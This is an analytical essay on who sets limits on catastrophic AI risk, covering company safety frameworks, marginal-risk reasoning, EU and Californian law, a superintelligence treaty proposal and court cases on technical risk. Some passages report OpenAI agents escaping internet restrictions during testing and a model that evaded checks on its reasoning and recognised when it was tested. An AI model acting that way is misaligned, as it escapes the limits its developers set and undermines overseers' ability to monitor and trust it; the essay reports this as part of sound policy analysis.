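| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Enough help with major attacks to add expected harm "at severe scale" | Its measures protect society only if others provide similar protection |
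| OpenAI, April 2025 | High: automating attacks on reasonably protected targets. Critical: finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help | It may adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable ones |

Google DeepMind's threshold depends on harm and OpenAI's on ability, so the same model could cross one and not the other. Meta's third approach, chosen in February 2025, names outcomes it considers intolerable and tests whether a model could uniquely enable someone to bring them about. xAI's *Risk Management Framework* of August 2025 does contain numbers, but they are test scores. It allows a model to answer fewer than 1 in 20 requests for restricted information, such as help with weapons. If nothing else stopped the 5% that got through in the example above, the expected deaths would be 500 a year.

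Companies have become more specific about severity since Koessler and colleagues wrote, partly because of new laws. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI wrote to comply with Californian and European rules, covers risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. Its earlier voluntary framework sets the threshold for severe harm at thousands of casualties, so an accident that killed 500 people would meet the first threshold but not the second. In the newer document, OpenAI says it estimates the probability of harm and won't deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds "acceptable levels", but its procedure for accepting a risk still gives no probability. OpenAI has been cautious in one respect, treating models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule that out.

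### How companies loosened their promises

In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its policy and dropped its promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic relies on the race argument that if a careful company stops alone, it only lets others pass it.

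The new condition, which requires a company to pause only when it is well ahead, may rarely apply. Amodei himself says that the leading American companies are often only a few months apart, Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. The condition also makes a pause least likely when competition is fiercest, which is when a company is most tempted to neglect safety. The change is hard to reconcile with the Seoul pledge, under which a rival's progress did not justify building a model with intolerable risks.

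Anthropic now publishes a list of safety goals with target dates, and its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records the goals it has completed or substantially changed. One goal was to find ways around its own safeguards at least as well as the hundreds of outsiders it pays to do so. Anthropic declared this goal complete in October 2026, ahead of its January 2027 target. The work is useful, but Anthropic both chose the goal and judged whether it had met it. It also plans to have a policy on the pace of development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

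In April 2025, OpenAI changed its Preparedness Framework. It stopped tracking the danger that models could manipulate people on a large scale, saying this did not fit its definition of severe harm, and began tracking AI that improves AI. A forum post, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, found the new structure more sensible but objected that OpenAI never states how sure it must be that a safeguard works, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

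Some critics claim that most of the industry has done the same. A caption in The Business Times' *If AI has a one-in-five chance of destroying us* says, without citing a source, that nine of the 12 leading AI companies set thresholds and then moved them under competitive pressure. The number matches a count by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, which Anterola and colleagues report. METR found that nine of 12 published safety policies contained capability thresholds, which doesn't show that any company moved one. Anthropic and OpenAI have clearly loosened some of their promises, but those two cases don't support the claim about nine companies.

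### Marginal risk

OpenAI's clause about rivals relies on the idea of marginal risk, the risk that one product or actor adds to what would exist without it. If another company releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own safeguards. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

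The idea is reasonable for some decisions, since a model protects nobody by refusing to explain something printed in every chemistry textbook. It becomes a problem when the risk that "would exist without it" comes from other companies reasoning the same way. Suppose companies A and B each have a model that could help terrorists.

| Models available to the public | Chance of a major attack each year |
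|---|---|
| Neither | 1% |
| Only A's | 5% |
| Only B's | 5% |
| Both | 5.2% |

Once both models are available, A and B can each truthfully say that its own model adds only 0.2 percentage points to the risk, even though the two models together have added 4.2 points. Withdrawing one model would lower the risk only to 5%.

The total can also grow slowly. If five companies each release two models a year, and every model raises the chance of an attack by a tenth of its current level, then after two years the chance is:

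1% × 1.1<sup>20</sup> = 6.7%

None of the 20 releases added more than about 0.6 points.

Meta's test has the same weakness, because a model can't *uniquely* enable an outcome if a rival's model enables it too. OpenAI's biology threshold partly avoids this by comparing each model with the tools available in 2021, so AI models released since then aren't part of the baseline. But when OpenAI's staff judge whether safeguards are sufficient, they may consider the risk from other companies' models, so the baseline can still shift as those companies release new ones.

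Aviation officials solved a similar problem by setting a limit on total risk and dividing it among an aircraft's possible failures. A regulator could likewise limit how much AI models may add to the yearly chance of an attack, say to one percentage point, and divide that amount among the companies. No company can do this alone, because it can't limit what the others release.

### The limits under pressure in 2026

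OpenAI's Critical threshold for hacking was meant to cover catastrophic risks, such as one person using a model to break into military or industrial systems. If a model reached the threshold, OpenAI would halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards. It expected to update the framework before any model reached that level.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical abilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. Eleven days later it published *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. It had paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error, for two weeks on the models it meant to release. Its largest planned training run was on hold, though smaller ones continued. OpenAI was also rewriting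 its safety framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Its new monitoring adds about 20% in computing overhead, according to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026).

On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* that Astra was Critical and promised stronger safeguards. It began releasing the model two days later, limiting its most powerful hacking abilities to a small group of testers. In late October, Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026) still used the April 2025 version of the framework to explain what Critical means. So OpenAI seems to have released a Critical model under rules it had expected to replace before doing so.

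OpenAI lost time and money because of the pauses, which is evidence that it takes its framework seriously. But the framework required a halt only until OpenAI had specified adequate safeguards, and it contained no standard for judging them. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the 25 days between the first warning and the confirmation were long enough.

In September, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models after an agent got around its internet restrictions, the Press Trust of India reported. It also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope in tests. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI confirmed that it had held the model back because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. It said it now trains its most advanced models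 without live internet access and requires a safety review at each stage.

Meanwhile, Critical models became ordinary products. In late October OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Terra to paying subscribers and developers at half the price of its predecessor. On 18 November it released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, both Critical. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that in a test on flaws in the Chrome browser, GPT-6.2 Astra ran an attacker's code in 53.5% of attempts, compared with 31.5% for the September model. Neither new model broke into a fully protected target. OpenAI tightened the restrictions on risky requests and admitted that this made the models less useful for legitimate security work.

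GPT-6.2 Astra was also the first model that OpenAI released at its High threshold for self-improvement, meaning that it helps OpenAI's researchers about as much as giving each of them a capable engineer as an assistant. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes findings from OpenAI's safety report that the model was better than its predecessor at evading some checks on its reasoning and showed more signs of knowing when it was being tested. He credits OpenAI with admitting that the model had reached the threshold, but doubts that the extra monitoring and checks would be enough when they mattered most.

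On 30 November, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models and postponed the early training of its next one from November to January, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. It will also wait 14 days before using a newly trained model for AI research. Mathur reports that no incident prompted the delay, and that Anthropic had found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems.

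Anthropic was therefore more cautious in November than its February policy seemed to require. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the company had been on the stock market for only 11 days and that its shares rose on the news. One day's trading is weak evidence against the claim that investors will always punish a company for slowing down. However, the same managers could have decided not to delay, and nobody outside the company could have forced them to.

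### Who decided and who could object

Under OpenAI's framework, a Safety Advisory Group of senior staff reviews the test results and safeguards and makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone he chooses, then makes the final decision, including whether to accept any remaining risk. The chief executive's office appoints the group's members for one-year terms and can decide without consulting them. A board committee can review decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision.

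The advisory group may ask outside experts for an opinion, and OpenAI brings in independent testers when they are available and it thinks a release needs them. For GPT-6.2, the company Irregular tested the models' ability to find unknown flaws. Employees can report suspected violations and ask for a summary of the results. None of these people can stop a release, whereas Cambridge's health commissioner had the power to shut a laboratory down. The public learns OpenAI's reasons for a release decision only when the company publishes them.

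Anthropic's Amodei announced the November delay in an essay. He argues that pausing AI development altogether is neither feasible nor desirable, but promises that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. Mowshowitz objects that Amodei doesn't explain why he expects to notice this in time. Nobody outside Anthropic can enforce the promise either, because it depends on what the company itself believes.

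Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have not given outside evaluators all the access they promised, because the companies want to protect their trade secrets. With full access, evaluators could discover that a company had broken its own rules, but they still could not change the rules or refuse a risk on behalf of anyone outside the company.

### A common limit based on expected harm

Anterola and colleagues propose a minimum standard that would apply to every company, which could still set stricter limits of its own. For hacking and biological weapons, they want to translate each company's threshold into expected harm:

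added harm = (attempts × chance of success × harm per success, with AI) − (the same product without AI)

They add up the results across kinds of attack and adjust the total for how widely the company releases the model. This solves part of the comparison problem, since Google DeepMind and OpenAI could then state their thresholds in the same unit. It also shows that a model might be acceptable inside a company but not on the open internet.

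Their example starts from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year. They consider a model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in 6 of 10 attempts. To keep the added harm below $1 billion a year, its developer would have to cut criminals' effective access to about 1.5% of what a public release would give them. That implies that a public release would add about $67 billion a year in harm. Most of the inputs are their own assumptions, and they call the results illustrative. They found too little evidence to propose a number for biological weapons.

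They therefore propose a trigger for hacking that doesn't depend on the dollar figures. Any model that can complete the whole simulated attack, even occasionally, would need stronger safeguards. In their data, no model released before 2026 had completed it. Outsiders could check whether a model meets the trigger by running the same test with the same computing budget, whereas now they often have to trust a company's private tests.

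The $1 billion figure is harder to defend as a limit. It comes from Californian and New York laws that use it to define a catastrophic incident, and Anterola and colleagues acknowledge that a single incident is not the same as a yearly total. In defining a catastrophe, legislators have not said how much expected harm from AI they would accept. The figure would also be far too loose as a limit on extinction risk, though Anterola and colleagues do not propose using it that way. At $14.2 million per statistical life, $1 billion equals about 70 lives, which is the expected loss from a 1 in 110 million yearly chance of killing everyone. That chance is about 7,000 times what Britain's criterion for large accidents would allow.

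A common standard would make it harder for each company to excuse its releases by pointing to those of other companies. But Anterola and colleagues concede that nobody could yet enforce it. California, for instance, can penalize developers for breaking their own frameworks, but not for failing to meet a common standard.

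## What governments have required of AI companies

Several governments, including California's, have started turning companies' safety frameworks into legal duties. For four arrangements, the table shows who sets the limit on risk, who checks that a company keeps to it, and who can stop a company that doesn't.

| | Who sets the limit | Who checks | Who can stop a company |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its Code of Practice | The company, which must justify its choice | The EU's AI Office and outside evaluators | The European Commission, within the EU market |
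| California's SB 53 | The company | State officials, mainly from the company's own reports | Nobody, though the state can seek fines |
| White House accord (voluntary) | The company | An outside auditor | Nobody |
| Proposed treaty on superintelligence (not adopted) | The treaty, as a cap on computing power | Inspectors and intelligence agencies | A coalition led by the United States and China |

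### Europe's duty to justify a risk

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models carry "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones. It presumes that any model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations falls into this category. These companies must assess and reduce the risks, protect their models from theft and report serious incidents, but the Act sets no numerical limit on acceptable risk.

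The European Commission, the EU's executive, had independent experts draft a Code of Practice that spells out the duties. The Code is optional. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that companies may show in other ways that they meet the duties. Meta declined to sign the Code in 2025.

Measure 4.1 of the Code's *Safety & Security Chapter* is the closest the EU comes to a rule on acceptable risk. For each major danger, a company has to define measurable tiers of model ability, including at least one that its model has not reached. It also has to explain why staying within its tiers keeps the risk acceptable, and add a safety margin in case its tests understate the model's abilities or its safeguards fail.

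Suppose a company sets its risk limit at a model that can answer 60% of a set of questions about growing dangerous viruses, and its past tests understated its models' abilities by about 15 points. A new model that scores 50% should then count as over the limit. Under Measure 4.2, the company may not go ahead until it has brought the risk back to an acceptable level, and it may have to withhold or recall the model. Allowing for the 15 points makes the company apply its limit more cautiously, but the company still chooses the limit and could have set it at 80%.

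Companies find that choice difficult. When the Future of Life Institute compared their frameworks with Measure 4.1 in late 2025, neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had explained how it set its thresholds. Anthropic had written that it was "uncertain how to choose a specific threshold". The institute found no public framework from the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud.

The Code does require each company to send the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, a report that justifies the remaining risk in detail, describes the conditions under which that justification would fail, and explains how the company decided to proceed. But the report is due only when the model goes on sale, and the AI Office can allow up to 15 more working days if it receives a shorter version first. Unlike an aircraft, a model does not need approval from EU regulators before its release.

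### What the Commission can do since August 2026

On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, get access to a model to test it, and require a company to reduce a risk, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). It can also fine a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €50 billion, the maximum would be €1.5 billion.

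The strongest power in the EU's AI Act is in Article 93, which lets the European Commission ask a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Commission can also turn safety promises that a company makes during talks into binding obligations. This is an advance on the companies' own frameworks, which give the chief executive the last word. But a recall removes a model only from the European market. It would protect Europeans from a criminal in Europe who wanted to use the model, but not from a model that escaped from a server in California.

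The attack on Hugging Face raised this problem at once, because OpenAI's agents broke out during a test, before the company had put them on sale. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) treats the case as the first test of the Act's reach. Some lawyers think the Act covers only models already on the market. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes a Commission official who said the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but would apply them once a model escaped and affected the EU market.

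The European Commission has so far asked companies for information. Its AI Office sent the first formal requests in late August, some of them about safety and outside testing (Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*). Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* notes that they were titled "Simple request for information" but were less simple than the title suggests. On 6 November the office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about how many incidents had happened and which had taken place in Europe. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said that companies had been reporting incidents but that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press (ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026)). She added that the companies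 sometimes don't know what their agents are doing.

Virkkunen has also suggested that a company that says its system is very dangerous should not put it on the market, though she acknowledged that such warnings could be marketing (cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*). As a legal rule, this would penalise candour. OpenAI would have had to withhold Astra because it admitted that the model was Critical, while a rival could have released an equally dangerous model by saying nothing. To avoid that, a regulator needs its own tests and staff who can run them. In 2025 the experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter wanted 100 people in the Commission's AI safety unit. They also warned that it was nobody's job there to follow developments at the frontier of AI.

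### California's line at 50 people

California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, places its main duties on companies with revenues above $500 million that train models using more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law* counts about five to eight such companies. Each must publish a framework, follow it, and define the thresholds it uses to recognise dangerous abilities.

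The text, which AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces, defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will materially contribute to one of two results in a single incident:

- death or serious injury to more than 50 people;
- more than $1 billion in damage to property.

The model must also have caused the harm in one of three ways: by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading control. An earlier draft, which a California State Assembly committee analysed, set the threshold at more than 100 people.

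New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, uses the same thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion, according to Anterola and colleagues. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* reports that an earlier version of the New York bill covered harm only if it was a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities. That phrase concerned who was responsible for a harm, not how likely a harm was allowed to be.

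SB 53 improves on the companies' frameworks in one way. A company may ignore the danger from information that people can easily find elsewhere, but only if the other source is not an AI model of the same general kind, so it can't excuse its model's danger on the grounds that a competitor's model is equally dangerous. The European Code allows that reasoning in one case, exempting a company from protecting a model against theft if a more capable model is already free to download. The exemption makes sense in any single case, because a thief could download the better model instead, but it means that one careless release lowers the security required for every less capable model.

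California requires a company that loses control of a model to tell the state within 15 days if someone is killed or injured. If nobody is hurt, the company has to report only in special cases, such as when a model deceives its developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. An attack like the one on Hugging Face might therefore go unreported there, although regulators could learn most from this kind of near miss.

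The Act also stops cities and counties from making new rules on how these companies manage catastrophic risk. San Francisco, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, could not adopt an ordinance like the one Cambridge passed in 1977. This removes local rulemaking as a way to press for stricter limits, although statewide rules are easier for companies to follow and a city represents only some of the people at risk.

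### Why a line needs a probability

A legislature that sets a threshold of 50 deaths or serious injuries defines which harms count as catastrophic, but not how likely such a harm is allowed to be, which is what Ines and Tom disagreed about. The threshold also puts an accident that seriously injures 51 people in the same category as one that kills everyone, so it doesn't indicate that the second should be less likely.

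Suppose companies A and B each have a model that could help someone release a virus that would kill a million people. Suppose also that both companies state the risk they will accept as a probability, which is unusual.

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance its framework allows | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10 million |
| Actual yearly chance with its model | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 1 million |
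| Expected deaths a year | 500 | 1 |
| Has it kept to its framework? | Yes | No |

California could fine company B but not company A, although A's model is 500 times as dangerous. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which a company with annual revenue of $50 billion takes in about every ten minutes. That seems too little to make B improve its safeguards, but B's lawyers would still have a reason to recommend a looser framework. B may loosen its framework at any time, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

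The European Code would be stricter with A. A would have to persuade the AI Office that a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of a million deaths is acceptable, and the Commission could ask A to reduce the risk or withdraw the model. But the Commission would have no number of its own to cite, and A could reply that its tiers are measurable, its margin is generous and its rivals do much the same.

Legislators had a reason not to set a numerical limit on the probability of catastrophe, since estimates of it are unreliable and easy to push below a limit. In SB 53, they gave transparency as the law's purpose and conceded that safety will depend partly on developers taking due care. Published frameworks and incident reports could eventually provide the evidence needed to set a numerical limit.

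This is a fair defence of a first law, but it doesn't justify leaving the choice to companies permanently. A legislature could define the limit in words instead of a number and still take the decision away from companies. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have forbidden companies to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or similar harm. "Unreasonable" is vague, but judges would ultimately have decided what it meant. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill.

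### A voluntary accord in Washington

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord on superintelligence. The Associated Press reported that the companies would "self-police", with internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. Trump called the accord morally binding, but nobody can enforce it in court.

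An outside auditor could catch a company that breaks its own rules, but the accord lets the companies decide how much risk those rules allow. Amodei, who signed it, wants a law that would go further and let regulators block a dangerous release.

Congress could also weaken state rules. SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it, so California's requirements would lapse if Congress adopted softer rules and barred states from going further. Voters in other states would gain a say over companies that are now regulated mainly by California, but they might use it to require less of those companies.

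### Who could speak for other countries

California has about 39 million people and the EU about 450 million, so their legislatures represent roughly 6% of those at risk. Other people may still benefit from their laws, because a company that makes a model safer in order to sell it in Europe will probably sell the same version in Lagos. But people in Lagos have no say in whether the Commission tightens or relaxes its rules.

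The United Nations Security Council can bind every country. Altman and Amodei briefed it on the dangers of AI in September 2026, the Associated Press reported. But only 15 of the UN's 193 members sit on it, and the United States and China, where the leading developers are based, can each veto its resolutions. The General Assembly gives every member a vote, so it has the best claim of any existing body to speak for people outside the countries that build AI. However, its resolutions on such matters are not binding, and many of the governments that vote there were never freely elected.

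Two days after the briefing, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for discussing incidents, according to Axios. The channel could make everyone safer by keeping one government from mistaking the other's accident for an attack, but it does not include other countries.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose something much stronger. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that superintelligence could cause human extinction, and they call even a 10% chance of that unacceptable. Their treaty would limit the computing power that anyone may use to train a model:

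- **Above 10<sup>24</sup> operations:** forbidden.
- **Between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup>:** allowed with approval and monitoring.
- **Below 10<sup>22</sup>:** unrestricted.

The ban would start at a tenth of the computing power that triggers Europe's extra duties and a hundredth of the amount that triggers California's. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, used about four times the permitted amount. Since better methods let developers build more capable models with the same computing power, the treaty would also restrict some AI research. Inspectors would monitor the specialised chips, and nobody could keep more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips or their equivalent, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site.

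Computing power is a crude measure of danger, but inspectors can check it from outside. The treaty is the only one of the four arrangements in which a company has no part in choosing its limit. Scher and colleagues concede that it would sacrifice useful technology, create some risk of authoritarian abuse and require political will that doesn't exist yet. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If only the United States and China stopped, they think someone else would probably catch up within a couple of years, so they want every country included, through sanctions if necessary.

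Other countries would have little control over the treaty. The United States and China would be the first members of its Executive Council, and Scher and colleagues want changes to require the agreement of only a few parties so that the treaty can adapt quickly. The two countries have about 1.7 billion people, or 22% of humanity, and Chinese citizens cannot vote their government out. A farmer in Malawi would be safer under this treaty than under the present race, which is a strong argument for it. But the two governments could later agree to raise the cap because both wanted the technology, and she would be exposed to the risk again without having a say.

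One remedy would be to let the council lower the cap alone but require the approval of, say, two-thirds of all member states to raise it. Delay also harms people, and a group of countries might hold up a safe technology until they are paid for their votes. Even so, a government that wants to expose the whole world to a new danger should need wider agreement than one that wants to wait.

### Whether governments can be trusted with the limit

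Critics of government control complain of capture, slowness and poor representation, and each complaint has some support here. The companies write the thresholds that European and Californian officials enforce, and six of them signed the accord meant to restrain them. The drafters of the European Code praised Britain's AI Security Institute for hiring from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, but these recruits may have divided loyalties as well as expertise. The Commission sent its specific questions about incidents nearly four months after the Hugging Face attack, and by then OpenAI had put two more Critical models on sale.

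The usual reply is that people can remove governments and sue them. Californians elect the attorney general who enforces SB 53, and they can replace the legislators who wrote it. The European Parliament can force the whole Commission to resign, and a company can challenge a recall in court. Outside OpenAI and Anthropic, only investors can dismiss a chief executive for accepting too much risk, and they may want him to accept more.

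This reply works for Californians and Europeans but does little for everyone else. It is also weaker than it sounds in California, where only the attorney general can seek the fines, so a resident who believes a company has broken its framework cannot bring a case herself. SB 53 also exempts incident reports from the state's public records law, and from 2027 the state will publish only anonymous summaries. Some secrecy is necessary, but voters who don't know which company had a near miss, or what officials did about it, have little basis for deciding whether to keep those officials.

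## Courts and decisions about catastrophic technical risk

A Californian who cannot enforce SB 53 herself might still ask a judge to overturn a regulator's decision or to order a company to stop. Judges seldom rule on whether a risk is acceptable. When they review an official decision, they usually ask narrower questions:

- Did the official have legal authority to make it?
- Did the official follow the required procedure?
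- Do the official's reasons fit the evidence?
- Does the decision respect people's rights?

Suppose a ministry licenses the experiment that Ines and Tom disagree about, and Tom sues. He could win if the ministry had no power to license it, skipped a compulsory hearing or ignored a report that contradicted its estimate of the risk. He would probably lose if he argued only that a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone is too high. If he won because of the hearing or the report, the ministry could correct the mistake and issue the same licence again.

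### Who may sue over a small chance of harm

American federal courts hear a case only from someone with standing. The plaintiff must show an actual or threatened injury, which the defendant caused and which a court order would probably remedy. Small risks make the first requirement hard to meet. In 2006 a federal appeals court considered an environmental group's challenge to a rule on methyl bromide, a pesticide that damages the ozone layer. By one estimate, the rule gave each person a lifetime chance of about 1 in 200,000 of getting a non-fatal skin cancer. The group had nearly half a million members:

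500,000 × 1/200,000 = 2.5 members

The court accepted this as an injury. In 2009, however, the Supreme Court refused in *Summers v. Earth Island Institute* to let a different group rely on the probability that some unnamed member would suffer harm. The legal scholar Mank (2011) discusses what is left of the earlier ruling, and has argued that courts should ask whether there is a "realistic threat" of harm.

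Counting a group's members doesn't work for extinction risk. A one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone gives a group of 500,000 people half an expected death, but the chance that the group loses anyone is still one in a million, because its members would all live or all die.

A plaintiff who wants a judge to stop an activity before trial must also show that irreparable harm is likely. In a 2008 case about the navy's use of sonar, the Supreme Court held that a possibility of harm isn't enough. A one-in-a-million chance of harm isn't likely in any ordinary sense, however large the loss.

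### Nuclear waste and the frontier of science

Plaintiffs who get past these obstacles face judicial deference, a court's practice of accepting the judgement of an agency or legislature on matters that body is thought to understand better. The leading American case on deference to scientific predictions is the Supreme Court's *Baltimore Gas & Electric Company v. Natural Resources Defense Council Inc* (1983).

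The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major actions before taking them. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) didn't want to argue about nuclear waste again for every new power plant, so it wrote general rules for its licensing boards. CaseBriefsCo's *Baltimore Gas And Electric Co. v. Natural Resources Defense Council* describes the disputed rule, which required the boards to assume that permanent storage of certain wastes would have no significant environmental effect, so the waste could not count against a licence.

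Nobody had built a permanent store for nuclear waste, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) admitted that its prediction of how one would perform was uncertain. An appeals court struck down the rule based on that prediction. *Vermont Yankee Revisited* (McChesney, 1983) reports that Judge David Bazelon objected because the NRC had not let its licensing boards consider the uncertainty. The Supreme Court reversed the decision 8–0, the second time it had overruled the same court on this rule.

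Justice Sandra Day O'Connor wrote that the NRC had considered the uncertainty and disclosed it, which was all NEPA required. The NRC had also made cautious assumptions elsewhere, for example that all the radioactive gases in the spent fuel would escape before the repository was sealed. She added that a court must generally be "at its most deferential" when an agency makes predictions in its own field at the frontiers of science.

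The argument for deferring to the agency is that it knows more about geology than judges do and that Congress gave it the decision. But an agency's expertise is least reliable at the frontier of science, where it has no track record, so the rule protects an agency most when its evidence is weakest.

The assumption of zero leakage also contained a value judgement. A 1% chance of a leak that would eventually kill 10,000 people amounts to 100 expected deaths, or one per reactor across 100 reactors. One expected death might not change the decision on any single plant, but a board that had to assume zero could not consider it. Bazelon wanted the boards to see the uncertainty and weigh it themselves, which would not have required judges to assess the geology. The Supreme Court left the choice to the NRC, which could have let the boards do this. The United States still has no permanent store for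 the waste from its power plants, so nobody has tested the prediction that none will leak.

### Kalkar and the risk that citizens must bear

Germany's Constitutional Court can consider whether a law protects people's right to life. In 1972 officials licensed a fast breeder, a newer type of nuclear reactor designed to produce more fuel than it uses, at Kalkar, near the Dutch border. According to Quimbee's *Kalkar Case I*, a farm owner challenged the licence. The law required operators to take every necessary precaution in light of existing science and technology, and a lower court thought this too vague for something so dangerous.

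The Constitutional Court upheld the law in 1978. It agreed that the legislature, not officials, has to "make all crucial decisions in fundamental normative areas" (University of Texas School of Law translation), especially where basic rights are at stake. The Court held that the German parliament had done so when it chose to allow nuclear power. It saw an advantage in leaving the details open, because safety requirements could then keep up with science. It added that if unforeseen dangers undermined the original choice, the constitution might oblige parliament to reconsider it.

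The Court also refused to demand absolute safety, because hardly any technology could meet that standard. Officials must guard against the dangers that practical reason can identify, and citizens must bear the remaining uncertainty, which German lawyers call the residual risk. As Rybski notes, the idea has been controversial, but the Court has applied it consistently since.

Kalkar gives elected representatives more responsibility than Baltimore Gas does, because it requires them to decide whether a society should use a dangerous technology at all. But the German parliament never had to say how large a chance of disaster it accepted. The standard of "practical reason" took the place of that limit, and officials and engineers decided what it meant.

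The reasoning also covers only citizens, who share in the benefits and can vote the government out. Dutch families living near Kalkar could do neither in Germany, although their own government was a partner in the project. Politicians eventually stopped the reactor. The state government withheld the operating permit, and the federal government abandoned the finished plant in 1991.

### The suits against the collider

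In March 2008 Luis Sancho and Walter Wagner asked a federal court in Hawaii to stop the Large Hadron Collider, which CERN was about to start near Geneva. They feared that it would create a black hole, a strangelet or another exotic particle that would destroy the Earth. They could not easily sue CERN in Europe, because a Swiss court had dismissed a similar suit on the ground that treaties give CERN immunity there (Johnson 2009, *The Black Hole Case*). So they argued that the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) required the American government, which had helped pay for the machine, to study its dangers first.

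In *Sancho v. U.S. Department of Energy et al* (2008), the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii had to decide whether the Large Hadron Collider was a "major Federal action". The United States had paid $531 million of the collider's reported $5.84 billion cost, about 9%, and had helped to build 38 of its roughly 1,890 magnets. It could attend meetings of CERN's council but not vote. Judge Helen Gillmor decided that this was too little money and control for the collider to qualify, and dismissed the case. She wrote that the debate was "of concern to more than just the physicists", but that it belonged in the political process.

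Wagner appealed. According to Tan, the government had argued that he had no injury of his own because the collider could harm him only by destroying the whole world. The Atlantic Legal Foundation (2009), which filed a brief for a group of physicists, made a similar point. But Wagner's death would still be an injury to him if everyone else died too. If courts accepted the government's argument, people could sue a company that endangered one street but not one that endangered everyone.

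The Ninth Circuit's *Luis Sancho, et al v. US Department of Energy, et al* (2010) did not adopt that argument. It upheld the dismissal because Wagner had shown only a "speculative fear of future harm". It added that the American government could not have caused the feared disaster, since it didn't control the collider, and that an order would achieve nothing, since nobody had properly served CERN with the lawsuit. No American judge had examined whether the machine was safe, and the Ninth Circuit marked its decision as not setting a precedent.

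A German woman living in Zurich, about 220 kilometres from CERN, came closer to a ruling on the danger. Germany is a member of CERN, and she wanted its government to press for limiting the collider to energies that older machines had already used. The Federal Constitutional Court (2010) refused her complaint in February 2010. It didn't require her to go through a full trial first, because the collider would probably reach the energy she feared before the trial ended.

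The principles it stated were far stricter than the American ones. The greater the possible harm, the lower the probability at which the state must act. Apocalyptic harm must be practically excluded. If scientists are discussing a comprehensible way in which such a disaster could happen, the state must take suitable precautions and stop any part it is taking in the activity.

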